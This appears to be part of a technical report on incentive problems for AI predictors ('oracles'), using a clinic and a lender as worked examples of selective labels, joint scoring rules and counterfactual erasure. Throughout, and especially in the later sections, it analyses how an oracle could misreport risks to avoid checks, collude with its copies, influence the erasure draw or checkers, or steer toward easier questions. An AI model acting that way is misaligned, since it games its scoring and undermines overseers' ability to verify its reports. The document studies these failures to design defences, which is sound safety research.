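Valdrighi and colleagues show how far retraining can go wrong even without any incentive to steer. In their example, 10% of a lender's applicants are type A, 90% are type B, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number, θ, which ranges from 0 to some limit M. It gives type A a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and type B one of 1/(1 + e^θ), so raising the prediction for one type lowers it for the other. The lender approves applicants whose predicted probability is at least 50%.

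If the lender could see whether every applicant would repay, the average logarithmic loss would be

0.9 ln(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^(−θ)).

This increases with θ, so the best choice is θ = 0. The model then predicts that everyone has a 50% chance of repaying, and the lender approves them all.

But if the lender starts with any θ above zero, it refuses everyone of type B. The only repayments it sees come from type A, and on those the loss is ln(1 + e^(−θ)), which decreases as θ grows. Retraining therefore moves θ to M, as far from the correct value as the range allows. With M = 5, the model gives type A a 99.3% chance of repaying and type B a 0.7% chance. Its loss on approved loans is only 0.007, but over all applicants it is 4.51, compared with 0.69 at θ = 0.

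No applicant in this example changes their behaviour in response to the model. Each retraining also uses a dataset completed before the new model existed, so fixing the labels within each run would not have helped.

The example is deliberately extreme. A more flexible model could treat the two types separately and remain uncertain about type B, as a good Bayesian predictor should. It would still have no repayment data for type B, so its predictions for that type would depend on its prior.

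### Assuming the worst about missing cases

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to include the refused applicants in training and assume the worst about them. Suppose the lender knows that a refused applicant's true chance of repaying, α, lies between l and u. If the model's loss would be ℓ₁ after repayment and ℓ₀ after default, its expected loss is

ℓ₀ + α(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀).

This changes in a straight line with α, so the worst case is always at l or u. To make training easier, the paper replaces the larger of the two values with a smooth upper bound,

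ℓ₀ + ln(e^(l(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)) + e^(u(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀))).

Approved applicants keep their ordinary loss. If the lender knows nothing about a refused applicant, the limits l and u are 0 and 1, and the smooth bound is lowest at a prediction of 50%. With narrower limits, the best prediction for that applicant lies between them.

The lender can narrow the limits on a refused applicant's chance of repaying by looking at similar applicants whose loans it approved. The paper assumes that the chance of repaying changes by at most L for each unit of difference between applicants. If L is 0.15 and an approved applicant one unit away has a 60% chance of repaying, the refused applicant's chance must be between 45% and 75%.

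The paper proves that retraining in this way stays within a fixed distance of the stable model, which is optimal for the population it creates. The proof assumes that retraining with complete labels would eventually settle on that model. The guaranteed distance shrinks when the lender refuses fewer people or has narrower limits for those it refuses.

The experiments used a simulated lender based on FICO credit data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Credit scores rose or fell in response to the model, and the training objective penalised differences between Black and white applicants' average scores. The average gap between the limits for refused applicants soon fell to about 0.1 and later to 0.08. The worst-case method ended closer to the stable model than any alternative. Adding data from the previous three rounds barely improved on using only the latest approved loans, because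 the same kinds of applicant were missing each time.

In the main experiments the lender knew the correct L, which was 0.15 in the simulation. Other runs gave it a wrong value:

| L used by the lender | Distance from the stable model | Loss over all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.159 | 0.336 |
| 0.15 (correct) | 0.212 | 0.336 |
| 0.225 | 0.282 | 0.336 |
| 0.287 (estimated from random approvals) | 0.363 | 0.337 |

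Setting L too low gave a better result, but it removes the guarantee, because the true chance of repaying may then lie outside the limits. The loss barely changed across the table, so a poor estimate of L did little harm, at least in this simulation. In runs where the model affected credit scores more strongly, one competing method also matched the loss achieved with complete labels.

A lender that applies a strict threshold cannot learn L from its approved loans, because two populations could look identical above the threshold and differ below it. The estimate in the last row came from 2,000 applicants whom the lender approved at random, regardless of their scores. Without such a sample, the lender has to rely on expert judgement about people it has never lent to.

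### Heart patients whom nobody tested

The lender in Valdrighi and colleagues' work decides using only information that the model also has, so its records are accurate for the kinds of applicant it approves and missing for the rest. Doctors often act on information a model doesn't have, which can distort even the results that are recorded.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a severe case in the diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm it by catheterisation, an invasive test that few patients get. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, clearly shows some forms of the condition but may look normal in others, such as unstable angina.

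The researchers trained three models on the ECGs of catheterised emergency patients to predict who would need a procedure to restore blood flow. They tested the models on 65,854 emergency visits in which the patient had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. Nobody knew which of these patients had the condition, so the researchers checked who had a major cardiac event within 30 days. They also tested models trained on specific diagnoses from a Chinese hospital, where every patient in the dataset had an invasive heart test.

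| What the model learned to predict | AUC for procedures, catheterised patients | AUC for cardiac events, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures to restore blood flow (three models) | 0.740–0.770 | 0.381–0.478 |
| Heart attacks from a blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |
| All acute coronary syndromes | 0.687 | 0.517 |

Among untested patients, the models in the first row tended to give higher scores to people who were less likely to have a cardiac event. Schubert and colleagues attribute this to how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets catheterisation only if something else is alarming, such as severe symptoms or a blood test result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore go with a higher chance of disease. A model given only the ECG learns this pattern and applies it to untested patients, for whom a normal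 ECG is reassuring.

Cardiac events are an imperfect substitute for the missing diagnoses, so some of the fall in AUC could come from the change of outcome. But the model trained on blocked arteries, which usually show up on an ECG, did well on the same substitute. The team also reproduced the reversal in a simulation where the model's risk estimates were exactly right for tested patients. In the most selective version, the simulated doctors tested 90% of patients who had a warning sign unavailable to the model. They tested the other patients more often when the signal available to the model indicated higher risk. The model's AUC among untested patients fell to 0.38.

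Weighting the simulated patients by their chance of being tested fixed the problem only when the weights included those hidden signs. Weights based on the model's own inputs did not prevent the reversal. The clinic would have the same problem if its doctors ordered biopsies after feeling a lump.

No predictor influenced who had these tests, and nobody selected the records with bad intentions. Even from a closed, accurate dataset that nobody has manipulated, a model can learn something false about the people the dataset leaves out.

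### The cost of doing without fresh feedback

A predictor trained on a fixed dataset cannot learn from its latest mistakes. The kidney model in the silent trial, for example, failed on new patients until researchers corrected it. Bengio and colleagues assume that the causal laws behind future events also applied to past ones. Even if that is true, an old dataset may contain little evidence about conditions that only recently became common.

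They reply that a predictor can use new information without training on it. The scaffold can search databases or run calculations and include the results in a question, so the predictor could read this morning's news before forecasting an election. But it won't learn from the news that its forecasts for a certain kind of election have been 10 points too high, unless someone has recorded those forecasts and compared them with the outcomes. The proposal depends on the next training run to correct systematic errors like this.

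The delay matters less where outcomes arrive slowly. If tumours take a year to confirm, a clinic that retrains its predictor annually loses little by waiting. The delay would matter more for a system that predicts fraud, because criminals can change their methods within days.

Bengio and colleagues train their predictor from scratch because an existing language model may have learned to imitate human goals. They accept a further drawback by doing so, since AlphaBet and similar forecasting systems get much of their knowledge from such models.

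The clinic can limit the bias in later runs by biopsying a random 5% of its patients every year, whatever their reported risk, and adding the results to the next dataset. This takes about 400 extra biopsies a year, as many as the audits did. The lower-risk group would then keep supplying results even if a predictor had underestimated its risk.

Even with the labels fixed, the clinic still has to pay for random testing, but mistakes in that testing are less dangerous. If doctors skip the biopsy for some patients with low reported risks, an oracle scored on the biopsy results gains by reporting low risks. A predictor whose training has already ended gains nothing by doing so, although its successor will learn from a biased sample.

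## Scoring rules that make the predictor indifferent to what is checked

The remedies so far stop the oracle from influencing which of its answers are scored. Another approach still uses the answers to decide who gets checked, as the clinic does, but changes the score so that the oracle gains nothing by steering that decision.

### A repair that fails

Giving every unchecked question the same fixed score fails because questions differ in difficulty. An apparent improvement is to give each unchecked question the expected score implied by the oracle's report. If the oracle reports 0.29 and nobody tests the patient, the clinic assigns it a loss of 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.2059, which is the loss an honest oracle would expect at that risk.

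The calculation that shows why this fails is original to this report. As before, r(p) is the probability of a check after a report of p, and G(q) is the expected score of honesty. The oracle's expected score becomes

V(p) = r(p)S(p, q) + (1 − r(p))G(p),

and its slope at the honest report is

V′(q) = (1 − r(q))G′(q).

The terms containing r′(q) cancel, so a small lie now benefits the oracle by exaggerating its confidence rather than by changing the chance of a check. For the Brier loss, G′(q) is 2q − 1, which pushes reports below 0.5 towards 0 and reports above 0.5 towards 1.

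This happens even if the checking probability is the same for every report. If the clinic checks 90% of patients at random, the best report for a patient at 0.35 is about 0.33. If it checks half, the best report is 0. Under the clinic's threshold rule, the oracle can reduce its total loss to zero by reporting 0 for everyone, because then nobody gets a biopsy. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) similarly concludes that when agents report their own abilities, applying a proper scoring rule to only some of them does not make them truthful.

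The repair fails because the oracle's report determines the adjustment. Suppose the clinic could instead subtract G(q), a figure the oracle could not influence, from the score of every checked answer. The expected score would be r(p)[S(p, q) − G(q)], which for the Brier loss is −r(p)(p − q)². This is zero for an honest report and never positive, so no lie could have a higher expected score than an honest report, however the chance of a check depended on the report. But a lie that prevented any check would also score zero, so the oracle would have no reason to avoid it.

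The clinic does not know q. Rubi Hudson's method gets it from a second predictor, while Boeken and colleagues estimate it from outcomes.

### Paying predictors to beat each other

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, two or more predictors forecast the result of every available action. The decision maker takes one action, observes the outcome, and pays each predictor its own score minus the average score of the others:

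Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − average of s(pⱼ, q) over the other predictors.

Here s is an ordinary proper scoring rule, and the forecasts are those for the action taken. The payments always add up to zero.

The expert in the earlier example knew that one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%. Without a rival, the expert could raise the expected logarithmic score from −0.693 to −0.562 by misleading the decision maker into choosing the second action. If a second expert makes the same forecast for that action, both score −0.562 and each receives zero, because the easier question helps both experts equally.

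Hudson's decision maker is also optimistic. It believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. If one expert understates the first action's chances at 20% and the other honestly says 50%, the decision maker still takes the first action, and the liar loses 0.223 to the honest expert. If both experts overstate the second action's chances at 60%, the decision maker takes the second action. Either expert could then gain 0.253 by switching to an honest 25%, which wouldn't change the decision.

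Neither pair of lies is an equilibrium, meaning a set of reports in which no predictor can gain by changing only its own report. Hudson proves that if at least two predictors know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and every predictor forecasts that action honestly. Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result does not apply, because it concerns a single expert.

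A second theorem shows that no other symmetric scoring rule can do this, except for variants that add a term depending only on the other predictors' reports. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build this kind of competition into training deliberately.

The actions must also be specific. If someone asks only about "pizza" or "a hamburger", the predictor can steer them towards a restaurant whose food is easy to predict. A list of specific actions may be very long, but Hudson shows that the decision maker can search it by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which takes ten comparisons for a thousand actions.

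### Two oracles in the clinic

Hudson's theorems are about untaken actions, but the same reasoning works for unchecked facts if both oracles score zero whenever a patient goes home untested. Suppose the clinic tests anyone whom either of two oracles rates at 0.30 or more. For a patient with a true risk of 0.35, the expected payments under the Brier rule are:

| First report | Second report | Biopsy? | First oracle's payment | Second oracle's payment |
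|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.35 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0.29 | 0.35 | Yes | −0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| 0.29 | 0.29 | No | 0 | 0 |

If both oracles hide the patient, either can gain 0.0036 by switching to the honest report, so hiding is not an equilibrium. The uncertainty that made this patient worth hiding appears in both scores and cancels. The clinic also avoids the extra biopsies that random audits require.

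Oracles have only a weak incentive to be honest about patients whom the clinic is right not to test. If a patient's true risk is 0.20, both oracles could report 0.12 and still receive zero. Larger lies are riskier, because if one oracle reports 0.05, the other can report 0.30, which gets the patient tested and is closer to the truth. This threat keeps reports for that patient between 0.10 and 0.30. It doesn't constrain reports below 0.30 for a patient whose true risk is 0.01, because they are all closer to the truth than 0.30 is.

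Hudson also describes a stricter rule, under which the decision maker picks an action that the predictors disagree about whenever there is one. In the clinic, this would mean testing every patient who received two different reports. Predictors would then do strictly best by reporting honestly on every patient, since a liar could always lose to an honest rival. But slight random errors in the reports would send everyone for a biopsy, and Hudson's decision maker would then choose actions without regard to how good they were.

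Competition also cannot correct a mistake that both oracles make. If both wrongly believe that the lower-risk group has a risk of 0.28, nobody tests the group and neither oracle expects to gain from a test. A random audit would eventually reveal the error.

### Training a predictor against its copy

Hudson tested joint scoring on small neural networks. Each problem had eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the context, and a randomly initialised network supplied the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker chose an action at random, with a higher chance of choosing actions that had better forecasts. Training took into account how each forecast affected this choice, which made it easy for the predictor to learn to steer the decision maker.

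Some predictors trained alone, some against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts, and some against a version of themselves whose forecasts differed slightly because random parts of the network were switched off.

The predictors that trained alone became the most accurate on the actions the decision maker chose. Their accuracy over all eight actions rose at first, then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving at the same point. With both forms of joint scoring, accuracy rose on both measures and the decision maker's results kept improving.

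In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to steer. Training them against slightly different versions of themselves reduced the steering faster and further than leaving their effect on the choice out of the training calculation. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate version gains when the decision maker picks the action the two versions disagree about.

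Training against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the effect on the choice. When the two copies agree, the difference between their scores is zero for every action, so neither gains or loses from a change of action, and only the ordinary pressure towards accuracy remains.

The experiments are a limited test of the theory, because in the main runs every action had some chance of being taken and the networks could not plan. The results changed little, however, when Hudson excluded actions of below-median value. In *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson treats the theorems as the main result because they are meant for systems that behave more like agents than the models of the time did.

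### When the predictors know different things

The theorems assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* points out that a rival that knows nothing and rates every outcome equally likely gets the same score whatever happens. Subtracting that constant from the predictor's own score leaves the difference between easy and hard questions unchanged, so the incentive to steer returns.

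An earlier post by Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, *Conditional Prediction with Zero-Sum Training Solves Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the example of two systems that predict how people will rate films. One always forecasts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*, so the other gains by steering people towards it.

When two oracles know different things, one can again gain by telling the clinic the same lie as before. The 100 patients still look identical to the first oracle, but forty have a lump and a risk of 0.65, and sixty have a risk of 0.15. A second oracle knows about the lumps and reports both risks honestly. If the first oracle reports its honest 0.35, the clinic tests everyone, and the first oracle loses an average of 0.060 per patient to its rival. If it reports 0.29, the clinic tests only the forty with a lump, and the average loss over all 100 patients falls to 0.052.

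Hudson explains that, in general, each predictor does best by reporting what it would believe if it learned that the decision maker had chosen the action, and that this choice reveals something about the other forecasts. Hudson searched at length for a rule that avoids this problem and doubts that one exists. Predictors might converge on the same beliefs if they made repeated public forecasts, but they might also mislead each other early on to benefit from the resulting mistakes.

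Two copies of one model would have the same knowledge, but each copy would have to treat the other's report as fixed. A copy that expects the other to match whatever it does will expect a reward of zero from every report, so it has no reason to prefer the honest one. Hudson considers it an open problem to ensure that models treat each other's reports as fixed and continue to do so.

### Collusion and the rule for combining reports

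Two oracles cannot both raise their scores by colluding, because the scores add up to zero. They might still collude if they cared about something besides their scores. For example, if both preferred fewer biopsies, they could each report 0.29 for the lower-risk group and give up a gain of only 0.0036 per patient. A reader of Hudson and Treutlein's post replied that effective training would soon eliminate collusion. That is plausible when collusion makes forecasts much worse, but in this example the training signal against it would be very weak.

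Joint scoring also depends on how the clinic combines the reports. If it tests only patients whom both oracles rate at 0.30 or more, a single report of 0.29 prevents the test that would show it was wrong. Joint scoring still works if the clinic averages the two reports, and Hudson proves a general version of this for people who maximise expected value.

Averaging can fail with three oracles. If all three report 0 for a patient at 0.35, one oracle acting alone would have to report 0.90 to raise the average to 0.30, and would then score worse than the other two. Cooperation would help here, because two oracles could each report 0.45 and score better than the third. *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that averaging works for larger groups if predictors can form such coalitions.

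Hudson concedes that people who receive conflicting forecasts may not want to ignore the less favourable one. In theory, they could instead pick a predictor at random and follow its advice.

### Scoring the error without the difficulty

Boeken and colleagues need only one forecaster. They call a forecast observationally correct if it is accurate for the actions people might take after receiving it, and counterfactually correct if it is accurate for the other actions. The expert who gave the better action a 20% chance was counterfactually wrong but observationally correct, because the forecast for the action taken was accurate.

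Under some decision rules, a forecaster can lower its expected loss by misreporting even the forecast that gets tested. Suppose again that the first action succeeds 50% of the time and the second 25%. The decision maker takes the second only if its forecast is at least 40% and the forecast for the first is at most 40%. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. A forecaster who reports 40% for both gets the second action chosen and has an expected loss of 0.21, even though that forecast is 15 percentage points too high. If the decision maker chooses at random a third of the time, lying still gives a lower expected loss, 0.22 compared with 0.24 for honesty.

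Boeken and colleagues prove that the problem affects any scoring rule that can give a wrong forecast of an easy question a better expected score than an honest forecast of a hard one. For every such rule, some way of choosing actions rewards a false forecast about an action that people may take, even if every action has some chance of being taken. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' result, because their scores also use the probability that the action is taken.

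One solution is to score only the forecaster's error, which is the (p − q)² part of the expected Brier loss, and leave out the part that reflects the question's difficulty. Boeken and colleagues call the error the divergence. Suppose n patients receive the same forecast p under the same conditions, and a share m of them turn out to have cancer. The estimate of the divergence is then

(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

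Chance alone usually creates some gap between m and p, even when the forecast is perfect. The second term removes this effect on average. The formula needs at least two patients. With exactly two, it reduces to the product of the two forecast errors, (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p), where y is 1 for a patient with cancer and 0 otherwise. If the forecast is honest, the errors are independent and each averages zero, so their product also averages zero.

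In the clinic, this makes hiding the lower-risk group no better than honesty, since both have an expected score of zero. To make honesty strictly better, the clinic must give every patient some chance of a biopsy. An unweighted 5% audit is enough, because a report of 0.29 has an expected error of 0.0036 for every audited patient. Under the ordinary Brier loss, hiding would still be the better strategy with the same audit.

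Inverse-probability weighting can use a single result, but the clinic has to know how likely each check was. The divergence estimate doesn't require that probability, but needs at least two results. In simulations with samples of 2 to 46, Boeken and colleagues confirmed that their estimate was unbiased, while weighted scores based on estimated probabilities were biased in small samples. Neither method works if doctors order biopsies because of lumps that aren't in the records.

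The divergence also helps when forecasts change outcomes. Every self-fulfilling stock market forecast has zero error, so the oracle no longer scores better by choosing the most extreme one, but it also has no incentive to choose the one that is best for people.

A serious weakness is that the clinic cannot group patients by their reported risk. Suppose the oracle reports 0.20 both for patients whose actual risk is 0.35 and for an equal number whose actual risk is 0.05. Audits find cancer in about 20% of them, so the estimated error averages zero, but the patients at 0.35 go home without the biopsies they should have had. To prevent this, the clinic must group patients by facts it recorded before the forecast, and few patients have identical records. With joint scoring, a rival that told the two groups apart would outscore the oracle on the audited patients.

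### Paying for results

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and is paid according to how well it turns out. They prove that this scheme can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and what its expected value is. Rewarding other details of the forecast would encourage the expert to recommend actions with predictable results. The expert reveals the expected value by buying shares in the outcome at rising prices until the price reaches what it expects a share to be worth.

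This suits the clinic because the payments never depend on unchecked facts. Suppose finding a cancer is worth 1 and a biopsy costs 0.30. The clinic pays the oracle the value of each biopsy minus its cost, and nothing for patients who go home. The oracle earns q − 0.30 on average for recommending a biopsy for someone with a risk of q, so it recommends one for exactly the patients above the clinic's threshold of 0.30. It still has no reason to report accurate risks for patients below the threshold.

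Boeken and colleagues show how to add a bonus for accuracy, provided the bonus is always smaller than the difference in value between any two actions. In the clinic, the difference in value between testing and not testing shrinks to zero as a patient's risk approaches 0.30, so no fixed bonus is safe for every patient.

In a comment on Hudson and Treutlein's post, Oesterheld suggests using two predictors. One recommends an action and is rewarded based on the result. The other forecasts what will follow from that recommendation and is scored with an ordinary proper scoring rule. In the clinic, the second predictor's report would not affect who gets a biopsy. Unlike joint scoring, this works even when the two predictors know different things.

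Success is hard to define in advance, but Hudson objects that if people judge the outcome afterwards, a capable system might bribe or threaten them into a favourable judgement. Oesterheld replies that joint scoring requires people to compare huge sets of possible outcomes, which is much harder than judging one actual outcome and gives predictors more opportunity to deceive them. The clinic could use laboratory results instead of anyone's opinion, but the recommending oracle would then benefit whenever the laboratory wrongly labelled a healthy sample as cancer.

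## Whether the predictor can influence the draw, the checkers or later questions

Counterfactual scoring, audits and random choice of actions all assume that the oracle does not affect the draw or the checking. Alex Turner challenged this assumption in a comment on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. Turner pointed out that the loss comes from a physical system in the same world as the oracle, so the oracle's predictions could affect that system. Turner argued that making the system very hard to tamper with runs into the same problems as keeping a dangerous AI confined.

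### Influence over the draw

Under counterfactual scoring, an erased answer earns its score and every other answer earns zero. An oracle that could change the probability of erasure would therefore want more or fewer erasures depending on the sign of its score. If it honestly reports a patient's risk as 0.35, its expected reward is:

| Probability of erasure | Reward is minus the Brier loss | Reward is 1 minus the Brier loss |
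|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1%, as designed | −0.0023 | 0.0077 |
| 100% | −0.2275 | 0.7725 |

With losses, the oracle does best if no answer is ever erased, and with positive scores it does best if every answer is. By influencing the draw, it can gain at most 0.0023 with losses but 0.765 with positive scores, over 300 times as much. A developer who doubts the security of the draw therefore has a reason to use losses. It would also be easy to notice if the oracle made erasures stop or happen every time. At a 1% erasure rate, a run of 300 answers without an erasure would happen by chance only about 5% of the time.

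Much smaller changes are enough to reward a lie. If scored, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.2275 and a report of 0.29 has an expected loss of 0.2311. If reporting 0.29 lowered the probability of erasure from 1% to 0.98%, the lie would have the better expected score. The clinic would need about two million answers for each of the two reports to detect this difference in erasure rates.

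Random audits and random choice of actions are both vulnerable if the predictor can influence the draw. Weighting doesn't help, because the clinic divides by the probability it intended to use, not the one the draw followed. A predictor trained only on past records has no such draw to influence.

Drawing after the oracle has answered, as Christiano recommends, hides from it which answers will count, but the answer could influence the draw. Drawing earlier prevents this, but the oracle might find out the result. The clinic could get both protections by asking an outside body to draw a secret number before the oracle answers and unseal it only after recording the answer. This still relies on the seal, a physical barrier of the kind Turner doubted.

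Boeken and colleagues' error-only score would remove an honest oracle's motive for influencing the draw. But under that score, an oracle that prevented every check would do as well as an honest one, so the clinic would still need a draw that the oracle cannot stop.

### Influence over the checkers

Wei Dai replied to Turner that isolating the answer and producing the label independently should make tampering much less likely. Christiano added that gradient descent, the usual training method, would not optimise for tampering. The question then becomes what kind of system training produces.

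Wei Dai then pointed out a gap in this defence, because even an oracle that tried to minimise the true distance between its answer and the label could do so by changing the label. To be safe, it would have to minimise the distance while acting as if it had no influence over the label. Wei Dai called such an oracle "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

Audits are more open to the predictor's influence than erasures because people read the answers. Suppose the clinic's pathologist looks less carefully at samples from patients with a reported risk below 0.30, and misses 10% of their tumours. If a patient's true risk is 0.35 but the predictor reports 0.29, the chance of a recorded cancer falls to 0.315. The expected loss is then 0.216, lower than the honest report's 0.2275, even if the clinic audits every patient.

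The clinic can prevent this by hiding the report from the pathologist. Hiding it from the doctor who takes the sample is harder, since that doctor may also use the report to treat the patient.

Checkers can also change between the answer and the outcome. In a post, Wei Dai considers an oracle that expects a hostile government or AI system to take control of its training signal. Such an oracle might give answers that benefit the future controller at its current user's expense. Questions that take years to resolve leave more time for such a takeover.

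### Easier questions in later episodes

Even with a secure draw and independent checkers, an oracle that cares about future scores could use today's answer to get easier questions tomorrow.

Suppose that if the predictor reports 0.35, doctors order a biopsy, and the clinic next asks whether a treatment will work, which is 50% likely. If it reports 0.29, they send the patient home, and the clinic next asks whether she will attend a routine appointment, which is 95% likely. Reporting 0.29 instead of 0.35 lowers the predictor's expected loss on the next question from 0.25 to 0.0475.

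The oracle loses by lying only if the first answer is erased, and gains only if people read the first answer and the next one is erased. With a 1% chance of erasure each time, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.0036 = 0.000036. The expected gain is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.2025 ≈ 0.0020, about 56 times the expected loss.

Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that a counterfactual oracle can still benefit from distorting its predictions if it cares about the questions it will receive. The same is true under audits, random choice of actions and any other scheme that scores the oracle's later answers.

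Armstrong and O'Rourke reply that the oracle's reward is already fixed when people read its answer. This works for an oracle that cares only about the current episode, so the discussion of Wei Dai's post turned to whether a training method could select for performance across episodes even if it calculated each reward separately.

A commenter called Ofer described a training method that would favour models that influence their later questions. It replaces all of a model's parameters with random ones whenever the model fails in an episode, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. A model that succeeds 90% of the time lasts ten episodes on average, while one that steers people towards easy questions and succeeds 99% of the time lasts 100. After a long run, the surviving model is therefore likely to be good at making its future questions easy, even though each update depends only on the latest result.

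Wei Dai replied that gradient descent works differently, because each update favours parameters that do better in the current episode, not those that sacrifice accuracy for later gains. Ofer agreed but thought the argument might still apply to evolutionary algorithms. Christiano did not consider Ofer's method episodic, since it optimises total performance. Evan Hubinger gave a more practical example, population-based training, which trains several models side by side and favours the most successful. If their success depends on several episodes, the method can reward a model for making later questions easier.

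The single-episode reply can also fail when many copies of an oracle reason alike. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle that treats its own choice as evidence of what the other copies do. Even if it cares only about its current score, such an oracle might accept a slightly worse one to make later questions easier, because its willingness to do so suggests that earlier copies did the same for their successors.

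The clinic could fix its list of scored questions before the oracle answers any of them. Doctors could still ask follow-up questions, but the oracle would get no score for answering them accurately. Alternatively, the clinic could score only the error, which would make easy questions no more valuable than hard ones to an honest oracle. But a later answer could still affect whether someone checks an earlier one, so the clinic would also have to commit to its checks in advance.

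### A second oracle after an erasure

When the system hides an answer, people still want to know what it was. They may be tempted to ask another oracle, but Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this. Let E₁ and E₂ be the erasure events for two oracles. People want the first oracle to predict E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome if nobody reads either answer. But its score depends on what happens after only its own answer is erased, and if people then ask the second oracle, that is

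E(F | E₁) = ε E(F | E₁, E₂) + (1 − ε) E(F | E₁, not E₂).

With ε at 1%, 99% of the weight falls on cases where people read the second answer.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a fictional company has a hidden profit of 6, which rises to 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. If people ask a second oracle whenever they lose the first oracle's answer, the second oracle's best answer is 6 and the first's is 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × 7.8 ≈ 7.78. With five reserve oracles, consulted one after another, the first oracle's best answer is about 10.1. Adding more reserves brings that answer closer to 10.5, the self-fulfilling prediction that counterfactual scoring was supposed to avoid.

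In the clinic, asking a second copy of the oracle can also bring back the incentive to avoid checks. Suppose that when the clinic hides an answer, it now asks a second copy and follows that copy's report, rather than testing every such patient as before. It orders an automatic biopsy only if it hides both answers. If both copies report 0.29 for the lower-risk group, the second report prevents nearly all the biopsies that would have been used to score the first. The measured loss on the first answers falls from 0.1375 to about 0.049.

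Neither copy can improve its own score this way if it treats the other's report as fixed. But a developer who compared models by their measured loss would choose the model whose copies hide patients for each other.

Rubi and Johannes expect operators to ask important questions again, perhaps in different words. Answers to other questions can also reveal the hidden answer. Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the oracle with a simpler one that gives fixed probabilities. The clinic could do this by showing doctors a standard risk chart during an erasure, so that they have less reason to ask again. The oracle would then predict what happens when doctors use the chart, and it must not be able to influence which chart the clinic chooses.

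### Separate draws and shared draws

Oracles can interfere with each other even when each is asked only once. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each using a counterfactual oracle to predict semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will read its own prediction, but expects people to read the other's. Only self-fulfilling predictions are stable for both.

With independent erasures, the result is slightly less extreme. Suppose two firms make public predictions for the company with a hidden profit of 6, and each firm hides its own prediction 1% of the time. When one prediction is hidden, people almost always read the other. If both oracles give the same best answer, a, it satisfies

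a = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (0.7 × 6 + 0.6a),

which gives a ≈ 10.39. The counterfactual answer, with both predictions hidden, is still 6.

A shared draw would hide both predictions at once and score them only on those occasions, which brings the best answer back to 6. Armstrong and O'Rourke already use one erasure event for several questions to the same oracle. The total reward is

R = I_E[S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(Fₘ, oₘ)].

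A shared draw extends this to every oracle whose answers could affect the same outcomes.

Sharing a draw also creates problems. A clinic that hid all its predictions on 1% of days would have three or four days a year without any. Competing companies would have to agree on a draw, trust whoever ran it and stop their customers from consulting an oracle outside the agreement. Traders might also react to the sudden disappearance of every forecast, so the oracles would learn to predict prices affected by that reaction instead of prices in a market without forecasts. An oracle that influenced the shared draw would affect every oracle's scores.

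Random audits don't need a shared draw to prevent leaks, because people are meant to read the oracles' answers. But when several oracles' reports influence the same test, the clinic has to protect the audit from every one of those oracles.

### Vague, late and voided questions

An answer selected by the draw may still go unscored. The forecasting platform Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" if the facts are too uncertain, and as "Annulled" if events overturn one of the question's assumptions. It does not score forecasts in either case.

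Forecasting questions are annulled fairly often. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, give Metaculus's historical annulment rate as about 8%. They used AI agents to write 1,499 questions, and an expert who carefully checked 100 of them concluded that three should be annulled. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources for the other two did not publish the necessary figures.

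In these three cases, the forecasts did not cause the missing data. A void rate that is the same for every report harms the incentive to be honest no more than a low erasure probability does. But if the void rate depends on the report, the incentive to misreport returns. Suppose 8% of the clinic's audits produce no usable result after an honest report of 0.35. If that share rises above about 9.4% after a report of 0.29, the oracle gains by lying.

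Sealing the oracle's answers prevents it from influencing which questions are voided, as long as the people who decide have not seen its report, but in an audit they may have read it. An oracle that answers in words can also make its claims too vague to check. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore limit questions to quantities that people can specify fully in advance, and the clinic can require a number as the answer.

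Under Metaculus's question-writing guidelines, administrators resolve each question, rather than its author or other forecasters. This keeps forecasters from deciding their own scores, but resolutions still depend on the administrators' judgement. The guidelines also exclude most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Under Metaculus's competition rules, correcting a resolution after the winners are announced generally does not change the prizes.

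Even when the terms of a question are fixed in advance, the oracle can influence whether it resolves if those terms depend on its report. Metaculus annuls a conditional question when its condition does not occur. In the clinic, the question "If doctors perform a biopsy, will they find cancer?" would likewise be void for every patient sent home without one. Under the threshold rule, the oracle can therefore void the question by reporting 0.29. To prevent this, the clinic has to ask whether the patient has cancer and commit to finding out regardless of the report.

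The expert in Bosse and colleagues' study needed an average of 13 minutes to check each question carefully, even with AI assistance. At that rate, checking the 1,000 results needed to tell 0.29 from 0.35 would take about 217 hours, not counting the time for the biopsies.

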